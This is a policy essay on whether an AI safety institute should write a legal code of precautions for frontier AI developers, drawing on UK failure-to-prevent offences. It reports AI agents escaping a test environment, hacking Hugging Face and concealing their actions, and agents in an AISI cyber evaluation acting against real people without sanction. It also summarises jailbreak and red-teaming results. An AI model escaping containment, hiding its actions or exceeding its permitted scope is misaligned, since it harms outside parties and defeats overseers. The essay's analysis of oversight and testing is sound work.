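# Whether an AI safety institute should write the code that defines adequate precautions for frontier AI

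## The institutes, and what a code of precautions would decide

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and researches advanced AI systems but has no power to license them, ban them or fine the companies behind them. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both study frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and both depend on the cooperation of developers, the companies that train those models. One proposal for making more use of such an institute is to have it write a code of precautions, a published document setting out what a developer should do to prevent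 serious harm from its systems.

The code would matter most in court. Suppose that a model has helped a stranger shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer faces trial for failing to prevent it. The developer does not dispute the harm, but argues that its precautions were adequate because it tested the model before release, trained it to refuse such requests and watched customers' accounts for misuse. The other side answers that a careful developer would have tested for longer or held the model back. To decide who is right, the court needs a legal benchmark, a standard for judging whether the defendant's conduct was good enough. Expert witnesses can supply one after the event, but a developer deciding whether to release a model would want to know the standard beforehand.

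As of December 2026, neither the UK nor the US has a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm from AI. Any account of how one would work has to be based on existing offences, and the closest model is in UK law on corporate crime.

### The offence and its defence

A failure-to-prevent offence makes an organisation guilty of a crime when someone associated with it commits a listed wrong and the organisation lacked proper procedures for preventing it. A well-known example is section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, under which a British firm is guilty if its sales agent abroad bribes an official to win it a contract and the firm lacked such procedures. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any director knew of the bribe, and the firm can be convicted even if the agent is never prosecuted. The agent counts as associated with the firm because he performs services on its behalf, which a court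 judges from all the circumstances and not only from their contract. The offence also covers foreign companies that carry on part of their business in the UK.

The firm has a defence if it can prove that it had "adequate procedures" in place to prevent such conduct. Sections 7 to 9 do not define "adequate", but they require the Secretary of State, the responsible government minister, to publish guidance about procedures that firms can put in place. The minister must first consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice, and may later revise the guidance. Parliament created the crime but left a minister to describe the conduct that avoids it, and did not specify in those sections how much weight a court must give that description.

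Parliament used the same design for fraud. The law firm Travers Smith, in *Failure to prevent fraud guidance published* (2024), traces the newer offence to the existing ones for bribery and for facilitating tax evasion. The offence is in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* and is punishable by a fine. It differs from the bribery offence in ways that anyone drafting an AI version would have to consider. It applies only to large organisations, defined as those meeting at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The defence is also worded differently, requiring the organisation to prove that it had such prevention procedures "as it was reasonable in all the circumstances to expect", or that it was not reasonable to expect any.

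Section 204 of that Act again obliges the minister to issue guidance. The Act became law on 26 October 2023 and the guidance came out on 6 November 2024. *Time to comply* (2024), by another law firm, Kingsley Napley, gives 1 September 2025 as the deadline for large organisations to comply. They therefore had almost ten months to prepare after the guidance came out, which was comfortable because most large companies already had fraud controls in some form. The same interval would be long for frontier AI, since a developer may release several models in that time.

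Neither offence, as it stands, would cover harm from AI. Both require a crime by an associated person, but a customer who misuses a model is not performing services for its developer, and the model itself is not a person in law. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes a case from the summer of 2026 that shows the gap. During an internal evaluation, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment, got onto the internet, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. On that account, no employee or contractor set out to hack anyone, so an offence modelled on the one in the Bribery Act would have lacked the underlying crime it requires.

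A minister could not close the gap by adding AI harms to the list of fraud offences either. Section 200 of the 2023 Act allows additions by regulation, but only of offences of dishonesty, offences similar in character to the original ones, and certain money laundering offences. An AI offence would almost certainly need its own Act, with a trigger tied to the harm or to the model's behaviour. That Act could reuse the 2023 Act's defence, with a code of precautions serving as the guidance on what the defence requires.

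### The two institutes

AISI began as the AI Safety Institute, the successor to a short-lived Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Conservative government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced models, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers on a voluntary basis. Evaluation means testing how well a model's safeguards hold and what the model can do, for example whether it can help someone acquire a weapon or commit a cybercrime, or whether it can deceive its operators and copy itself.

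The department also said the institute was "not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. This was partly because evaluations might miss the limits of a model's capabilities or fail to show that its safeguards work.

Both supporters and opponents of an institute-written code can cite this founding paper. A body that declines to call any system safe seems an odd author for a code defining adequate precautions. But the department listed "proposing best practices for safe development and deployment" among the institute's possible projects, which is close to drafting a code. The paper also rules out certifying models but not describing precautions. These are different tasks, because a developer could take every sensible precaution and still release a model that does harm, just as a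 firm with good anti-bribery procedures can employ a dishonest agent.

The institute took its present name in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change to Parliament in a ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He said the institute's work focused on AI risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. He also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, to work jointly with the Home Office, and acknowledged that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. A code from the institute would presumably have the same limits, so it would be of little help to a developer on trial over a discriminatory hiring tool.

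The AI Security Institute (AISI) now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. In July the government announced the break-up of AISI's previous department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), that department's functions were to go to several other departments, and responsibility for AISI was to move to the Cabinet Office. Consistent with this, the Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) in September. AISI's home page still describes it as a directorate of the science department. The web page for the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, is dated 30 November 2026 and still calls AISI a research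 organisation within that department. The wording on the website is most likely left over from before the move.

The ease of the change matters more than the minor confusion. In under three years, one minister renamed the institute by written statement and a Prime Minister reassigned it in a reorganisation. Neither change needed a vote in Parliament, because no Act establishes AISI or gives it duties or powers.

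The same is true of its access to models. The AI Security Institute advertises "pre-deployment access to leading AI models" and a privileged view of how companies develop them. It gets both through access agreements, under which developers voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but point out that it cannot legally compel any company to share a model and that only legislation could change this.

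The arrangement was interrupted in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government could ask companies to withhold access even when the companies had no dispute with the institute. Whoever writes the code needs to know what developers currently do and what their newest models can do, and AISI learns much of that through access that developers grant voluntarily.

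The American institute has a similar history. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Under the Trump administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. It stayed in NIST, and the Commerce Department wanted it to be "industry’s primary point of contact" in government for testing and collaborative research, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's president, Brad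 Carson, welcomed the continuity and urged lawmakers to make sure CAISI had enough resources and authority.

Like AISI, CAISI cannot license a model or order a developer to delay one. Both institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. CAISI now has "standards" in its name and is part of a standards agency, so writing a code would fit its description better than AISI's. But it would fit less well with CAISI's role as industry's contact point, because prosecutors might use the code against industry.

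### The promised statute

The UK's Labour Party has promised more than once to put some of this into law. Its 2024 manifesto, as Rough recounts, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After winning the election, Labour made a similar commitment in the 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation.

That pledge concerned developers. The government made its pledge about the institute in a January 2025 reply to a Commons committee, which the technology lawyers' society SCL summarised in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation, said they would shortly consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, and promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. The stated purpose of doing so was to strengthen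 the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers and support international coordination. A statute might have made AISI harder to abolish or move around, but on that description it would not have turned AISI into a regulator.

Rough found in October 2026 that the government had still introduced no bill to regulate the leading developers. It had obtained powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. The minister for AI was still keeping the option open that month. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary," which is much less definite than the manifesto.

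The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has put international agreement first. At the United Nations in September he called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, a few hours after President Trump told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein the technology in, as Hits Radio reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On 30 November Burnham gave the Liaison Committee, a committee of senior MPs, four principles for what he hopes will become a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under these principles, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the wrong hands. He calls them the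 start of a conversation about global guardrails in the transcript published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Domestic legislation will come after the international effort, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Principles this broad would not settle the hospital case. A court could not work out from "independent experts can check" how many weeks of testing were enough. Someone has to turn the principles into specific precautions, and ministers have begun to give that job to AISI without waiting for a statute. Narayan announced that AISI would take "a significant role" in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards, and promised an initial view of the priority areas that afternoon. The Prime Minister's Office went further in *We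 need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), saying that AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 meeting in Miami. So AISI is already doing something close to drafting, although there is no offence for its draft to inform.

### Drafting, issuing and enforcing

A code of precautions involves three jobs: drafting it, which means choosing its content; issuing it, which gives it whatever legal effect it has; and enforcing the law it helps to interpret. Debates about whether an institute could write the code tend to treat these as one job.

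The fraud offence divides this work among several bodies. Government officials prepared the guidance with help from the Crown Prosecution Service, the Serious Fraud Office, the Treasury and the tax authority, among others, according to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Failure to Prevent Fraud* (2024). The minister is legally required to issue it, and the UK government's *Guidance for the offence of failure to prevent fraud* accordingly cites section 204 as its authority. Prosecutors decide whether to charge a company, and may also offer it a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the case while the company meets agreed conditions. A prosecutor's view of the company's procedures can therefore matter even without a trial. If there is a trial, the court decides whether the procedures were reasonable.

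The objection that AISI is not a regulator is a good reason to keep it out of enforcement, as the founding paper already does. It does not settle who should draft the code, because drafting requires knowledge of the subject, not a power to fine. The usual argument for AISI is its expertise, which is a reason to let it choose the code's content but cannot alone give the code a place in a criminal trial. If AISI published a code tomorrow, developers could follow it and lawyers could cite it, but no Act would call for it, as section 204 does for the fraud guidance.

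Issuing the code is therefore the difficult step. Parliament could give AISI the power to issue it, but would first have to put the institute in a statute, as ministers promised in 2025. Or it could copy the existing offences and leave the power with a minister, who could issue an institute's draft unchanged, though nothing in section 204 would oblige the minister to do so. The fraud Act lets the Secretary of State revise "the whole or any part" of the guidance after consulting the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice, without the agreement of whoever wrote the first version.

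## The case for the institute as author

Supporters of a bigger role for AISI usually start with its staff's expertise. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an article calling for an AI bill, described AISI as "well positioned to become the regulator of choice" because of its technical expertise. The same reasoning applies to writing a code of precautions, which is a smaller job than regulating. AISI's staff have spent three years breaking safeguards, so they ought to know better than most officials what makes one effective. AISI also sees the unreleased models of several competing developers. If no public body writes the code, the developers will in effect write their own.

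### Knowing whether a safeguard works

In the hospital case, the developer says it trained its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack. The credit this training deserves depends on how hard the refusals are to get around, which only specialists can determine. They look for jailbreaks, ways of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model answers it anyway. A universal jailbreak works on a given model across a wide range of malicious requests.

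The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems. AISI's staff test safeguards by posing as attackers. They found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The effort required varied widely, however. In two tests of protections against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart, an expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new technique.

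The difference in effort is more useful to a code's author than the fact that every system failed. Every developer would fail a rule that demanded unbreakable safeguards, but a rule based on the effort needed to break them could distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Measuring that effort takes people who can defeat strong defences, and few public bodies employ them. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body. CAISI is much smaller, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano,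 used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

Developers' publications offer a partial check on AISI's reputation. Companies usually release a model with a system card that describes how it performed in tests. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, and none from CAISI. A company may want to show that a government has tested its model, but it has less reason to make up vulnerabilities and credit the government with finding them. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that the institute's biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic also uncovered new universal jailbreaks.

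Other evaluators also use AISI's tools. In April 2024 it released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, some of them in the US, and Beaumont says companies and academics do too. Shared software would help with a legal benchmark, because an expert witness could rerun a developer's test and compare the results. Inspect's popularity is only weak evidence that developers would accept AISI's view of which results are good enough.

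The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has a serious blemish on its record. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents it was testing took what it called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI disclosed the incident and later tightened the security of its tests. A developer on trial for poor precautions would surely bring up what happened. But the body that writes the code does not need a perfect record, and AISI probably learned something from the investigation about containing agents that a body without a laboratory would not know.

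### Comparing competitors

A developer knows its own safeguards in detail but knows its rivals' mostly from what they publish. The AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had agreements or collaborations with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere by the end of 2025, and it added Microsoft in May 2026. It passes on what it finds so that the companies can strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In July 2026 AISI also described attacks it had staged on frontier companies' internal monitoring systems, which outsiders rarely see.

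The comparisons have already produced a finding that a court could use. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent releases, while others resisted specialists for many hours. The AI Security Institute attributes the gap mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. It is harder for a developer to argue that its weak safeguards reflected the limits of the technology when a competitor did much better at about the same time.

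Under the existing fraud offence, the test is what procedures it was reasonable to expect "in all the circumstances". If an AI offence used the same words, the circumstances would presumably include what other developers had managed, which a court would currently struggle to establish. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the think tank GovAI, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. The first of its principles for a standard is comparability between companies.

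AISI's results also suggest that a single standard for every model would be a mistake. The same system can be well defended against requests about biology and poorly defended elsewhere, so the seven-hour figure may be far too demanding if applied to the cyberattack on the hospital. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, users can easily remove the training that makes the model refuse, and the developer cannot patch a copy it no longer controls. A workable code would need different provisions for different harms and kinds of release.

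Relying on comparisons that only AISI can make has drawbacks. The Trends Report does not name the systems in its safeguard comparisons, and AISI says the report is not meant to compare specific developers. A code could use confidential findings without revealing which developers they concerned, but a defendant would then be unable to check the comparison behind the rule. AISI's knowledge would also go out of date if developers stopped sharing models, which they are free to do.

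### The developers' own rules

Developers have begun writing their own safety policies without a public code. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found twelve published policies by December 2025. All the policies in METR's original 2024 review used capability thresholds. These are levels of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, at which the company promises stronger precautions.

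Under its own safety policy, a developer chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed it. That may work tolerably for internal management, but it makes a poor legal benchmark. If courts judged each developer by its own policy, a company with lenient rules would be harder to convict than one with strict rules, and every company's lawyers would have a reason to recommend leniency. Courts could rely on expert witnesses instead, but the experts would testify only after the event.

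This is a good argument for a public author, but it does not show that the author should be an institute. The author could also draw on existing work. METR's review also cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53, which both address some of the same questions.

### Guidelines already in print

Both institutes have written documents that contain much of what a code would need. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), usually called NIST AI 800-1, is the more detailed. CAISI wrote it, under its old name, as voluntary guidance on preventing people from using powerful models to build weapons, attack computer systems or produce sexual abuse images.

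It sets seven objectives for developers: identify how people might misuse a model, plan for those risks, protect the model from theft, measure the risks, reduce them before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do all this. The objectives contain 20 practices, each with recommendations for doing it well and a list of records that could show whether and how the developer did it. Under Practice 5.3, for example, a developer that cannot adequately manage a risk should consider changing or delaying the release. The matching record, which a court would want in the hospital case, gives the developer's basis for deciding that the risk was under control.

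NIST also lets a developer meet an objective in another way, and the developer can record why its method works at least as well as the suggested one. This flexibility would suit a criminal defence, since a court could treat the code as the normal way to comply without convicting a company that had found a better one.

However, NIST does not appear to have finalized the guidelines. It published the first draft in July 2024, received comments from more than 70 experts, and issued an expanded draft in January 2025. Comments on that draft closed on 15 March 2025. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still described the guide as a voluntary framework in an update marked March 2026.

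The guidelines are narrow in scope as well. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) noted that they do not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination. The guidelines also leave out accidental harm, so they would probably not cover the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to.

The AI Security Institute's nearest equivalent, *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), is shorter and concentrates on proof. It sets out five steps. First, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against which attackers. Second, it describes the safeguards it plans to use, which may block harmful answers, keep dangerous users out, or maintain the other protections over time. Third, it gathers evidence that they work, preferably with outside help. Fourth, it schedules regular reassessments because new jailbreaks keep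 appearing. Fifth, it explains in writing why it concludes that all this is sufficient. A template turns the steps into questions for the developer to answer.

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2025. The example is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A developer that had prepared one could show a court reasons it wrote down before the harm, which are worth more than reasons it thought of afterwards.

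Yet both documents leave the most important choice to the developer. AISI suggests that companies can derive their safeguard requirements from their own safety frameworks and usage policies. Under NIST's Practice 5.3, records should show that the risk fell within "the organization's risk tolerances". This is reasonable for voluntary guidance, but a legal code that did the same would hardly improve on the developers' own rules.

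The institutes have continued to write guidance. In July 2026, ten members of an international network, including the UK and the US, completed a first guidance document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices it considers most urgent. AISI said these practices could later inform formal technical standards, but that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

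### Turning a practice into a rule

Practice 4.2 of NIST AI 800-1 recommends red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards as an attacker would. The advice is sensible and fairly detailed. It says the team should have the right expertise, be independent of the developer, and know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. But a court would still need four more things before it could say whether the developer in the hospital case had done enough.

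| What the court needs | What Practice 4.2 provides | What a code would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | Advice to choose a measure of the red team's success | The result that counts as a pass |
| A duty-holder | Guidelines aimed mainly at the original developer, with roles for cloud providers, app makers and others | Who must test when one company builds a product on another's model |
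| A time | Testing linked to deployment, with no fixed dates | Whether to test before internal use or only before release, and when to repeat it |
| A form of evidence | A description of the exercise and a high-level summary of results | Which full records to keep, for how long, and who vouches for them |

A rule that filled those gaps might require a developer to have a model tested before first offering it to customers, and again after any major change to the safeguards. An independent team would have to spend at least 40 hours trying to get the model's help with an attack on essential services. The developer could release the model only if the team found no universal jailbreak in that time, and would have to keep the team's instructions, complete logs and findings for six years.

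A court could apply that rule, because a prosecutor could show that the team stopped after ten hours or that its members worked for the developer. But the numbers are invented, and a drafter couldn't use the NIST guidelines to choose between 20, 40 and 400 hours. AISI's tests at least suggest that hours of expert effort are a sensible unit, and its staff could estimate how many current models would pass at each level.

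The rule would also be easy to game, because a developer could pass by using a weak team that spent 40 hours finding nothing. NIST recommends that developers choose testers for their ability to succeed and give them incentives to do so. A code would have to define competence more firmly, perhaps by having AISI attack the same model and compare results. The argument from expertise is most persuasive here, because a drafter who had never broken a safeguard might not notice the loophole.

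Some practices may not be ready to be included in such a code. Commenting on the first draft, the software industry group SIIA asked the institute to label as "aspirational" any practices that lacked technical guidance on how to carry them out. According to a footnote in the second draft, some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science. If a code mixed firm duties with aspirations, developers would not know which ones they could be convicted for failing to meet.

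### ControlAI's proposal for a regulator

The campaign group ControlAI, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has taken the case for the institute furthest. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which ControlAI published in 2025, proposes making AISI an independent regulator with the power to write and enforce safety standards. It would oversee the design, development, deployment and monitoring of AI systems, and a new scientific advisory group would inform its work.

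AISI would control the industry through three licences. A developer would need one to train any model using more than 10^25 computing operations in total. Cloud providers and data centres would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and would have to check who their customers were. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need a third, which would be approved automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable. An AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

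Some things would be banned outright, including AI that surpasses humans at general tasks and AI that improves other AI. Models would also have to stay inside their designated environments, a rule that OpenAI's agents would have broken in the Hugging Face incident.

Making AISI a regulator that licenses developers would solve two problems that a code from the present AISI would face. The standards would have legal force, and a developer could not withhold a model from a body whose licence it needed. ControlAI presents the change as something the government had already promised, but the promised statutory footing would not have made AISI a regulator. Support for a statutory footing continues. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that speakers at an event in Parliament in September called for one, along with licences for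 advanced AI.

ControlAI has since drafted a law that would have the Home Secretary write the precautions instead. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Section 13 would require the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against improving certain dangerous skills in AI systems, such as carrying out cyberattacks. The minister would also have to give Parliament the evidence that the precautions were adequate, and review that assessment at least every six months.

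The bill shows how a code could be used in a criminal trial. Ignoring the prescribed precautions without a reasonable excuse would be an offence in itself. If the breach was closely connected with the risk of creating superintelligence, it would also be enough to prove recklessness on the more serious charge of developing superintelligence, unless there was evidence to the contrary. But following a voluntary code, such as one AISI published on its own authority, would be no defence to a charge of developing superintelligence intentionally. The bill doesn't name AISI, but it would let the minister hand enforcement to a public authority, and AISI would be an obvious candidate.

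### Testing skill and drafting skill

One immediate objection is that people who are good at breaking safeguards may be bad at writing rules. A tester needs to find only one way past a safeguard, while a rule-writer has to choose words that will cover models nobody has built yet, weigh the cost of each precaution against its benefit, and foresee how companies will try to comply as cheaply as possible. AISI has little experience of this, and the UK government said when publishing the Trends Report that it was not intended to make policy recommendations.

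Supporters can reply that the British government has many people who can draft rules and very few who can test a frontier model. AISI could get drafting help from the officials and prosecutors who prepared the fraud guidance. A lawyer can turn a well-specified test into enforceable wording, but cannot tell from legal training which test would reveal a weak safeguard. The American institute's work on NIST AI 800-1 suggests that technical staff can also organise a long document and revise it after consultation.

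The reply works well for most of what is missing from Practice 4.2. Experienced testers, with some legal help, are likely to give good answers about who should test, when, and with what records. The reply works less well for the threshold. Testers can say which attackers a 40-hour standard would stop and which models would fail it. But whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether reducing it further is worth delaying a useful model, depends on how much danger the public should have to bear, and AISI's expertise gives it no special claim to decide that.

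## The case for the institute as adviser, with a regulator or minister issuing the code

In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), eleven MPs from three parties on the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but pointed out that it is not a regulator. They wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept, and which safeguards should manage them, "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". On this view, AISI would supply the knowledge for a code of precautions, and perhaps the first draft. A minister or regulator would decide what the code required and answer for the result.

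### Two committees and a think tank

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation had made AISI's work possible but guaranteed very little. AISI might not see a model before release or learn of an incident, and no one has to act when its safety assessment differs from the developer's. In the hospital case, AISI could have warned that the model's refusals were weak, and the developer could have released the model anyway.

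The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. A code could help with eight of them, though in most cases only alongside a new legal duty.

| Gap listed by the committee | What a code could contribute |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | The thresholds, once an accountable person has chosen them |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Nothing, since only legislation can compel access |
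| No independent verification of safety claims | Who counts as independent, and what they check |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Precautions for models still inside the company |
| No safety evidence before release | The tests to run and the records to keep |
| No mandatory incident reporting | What to report, and how quickly |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Nothing, since this too needs legislation |
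| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Extra tests before a developer publishes a model's weights |
| Inadequate liability and redress | The benchmark for judging a developer's precautions |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Internal channels for raising concerns, though not protection from dismissal |

The committee thought five approaches might be necessary together: targeted legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation leading to a convention. The duty to prevent harm closely resembles a failure-to-prevent offence, although Parliament could enforce it through fines or civil claims instead of prosecution. Either way, the duty would need a benchmark, because no developer can prevent every harm.

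Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, had asked for a new regulator. After ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions, the committee called for an AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot a risk or prevent the harm.

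The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single independent regulator, with its own statute, to monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026) reports that the committee's members preferred to put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to codes, which a regulator can update faster than Parliament can pass a new law. The government's deadline to respond passed with no commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, by the campaign group Privacy International.

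The most detailed argument for keeping AISI out of regulation is the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with academics from Oxford and Cambridge. It recommended an Act that would make AISI independent but give it no regulatory powers. AISI would develop standards for testing and safety practice, and would monitor and publicly report whether developers complied. Existing regulators would handle enforcement, and a new one might eventually be necessary. In the meantime, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against politicisation.

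Ministers have not chosen among these designs. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, that the government was examining how existing institutions needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A witness said in evidence published by UK Parliament that AISI "complements the regulatory regimes" the country already has. That description fits an adviser better than a regulator, but it does not settle who would issue a code.

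Prime Minister Burnham's appearance before MPs on 30 November showed AISI acting as an adviser. AISI had just written to warn him that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, while stressing its uncertainty. Burnham quoted the letter, promised to publish it that afternoon, and announced four principles of his own. But in the transcript Byrne published, he also credited direct conversations with leading developers, including Anthropic. A minister considering AISI's draft code would presumably hear from the companies too.

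### Acceptable risk as a political choice

Suppose a minister asks AISI how long an independent team should attack a model before its release. AISI might answer that 20 hours would expose safeguards a lone criminal could beat, and that 40 hours would expose those an organised gang could beat. It might add that 400 hours would expose most of the remaining weaknesses but delay every release by several weeks. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier sample rule. Even with real ones, the minister would still have to decide how long to keep a useful model from people who would benefit from it, perhaps including the hospital's own doctors, to reduce the danger to patients who never agreed to bear it.

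Measurement cannot settle how much danger to one group is acceptable for the benefit of another. MPs can question a minister about that choice, and voters can eventually remove the government. Neither has comparable power over AISI's research staff, however skilled they are at breaking safeguards.

This is convincing about the headline number, but testers make many smaller choices of the same kind. They decide which attackers to imitate, which harms to look for, and what to conclude when a safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts. If AISI gave the minister one figure and called it adequate, the minister would unknowingly approve a political choice. The minister's approval would mean much more if AISI had to set out several options, with the likely harm and cost of each.

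The Tony Blair Institute also left some overlap between technical and political decisions. It thought it was too early to write risk thresholds into an Act, because nobody yet knew how to define them well. It suggested leaving such details to departments, regulators or, where appropriate, expert bodies such as AISI. Under that plan, AISI might choose some thresholds despite having no regulatory powers.

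The minister could choose the level of protection and AISI could choose the test. The minister might decide that an organised gang with a month to try should not be able to get a model's help in attacking a hospital. AISI would then work out how many hours of testing, by what sort of team, would give reasonable confidence that a model meets that standard. If AISI set the figure at 40 hours and new jailbreaks made that too few, it could raise the figure without reopening the minister's decision.

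A harder problem is that politicians may not decide at all, as the long wait for Labour's promised AI bill suggests. The first gap the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, which the committee says is for government to decide. Giving ministers the final say is therefore risky unless the Act also sets them a deadline or specifies what happens if they miss it.

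### Testing, writing and judging

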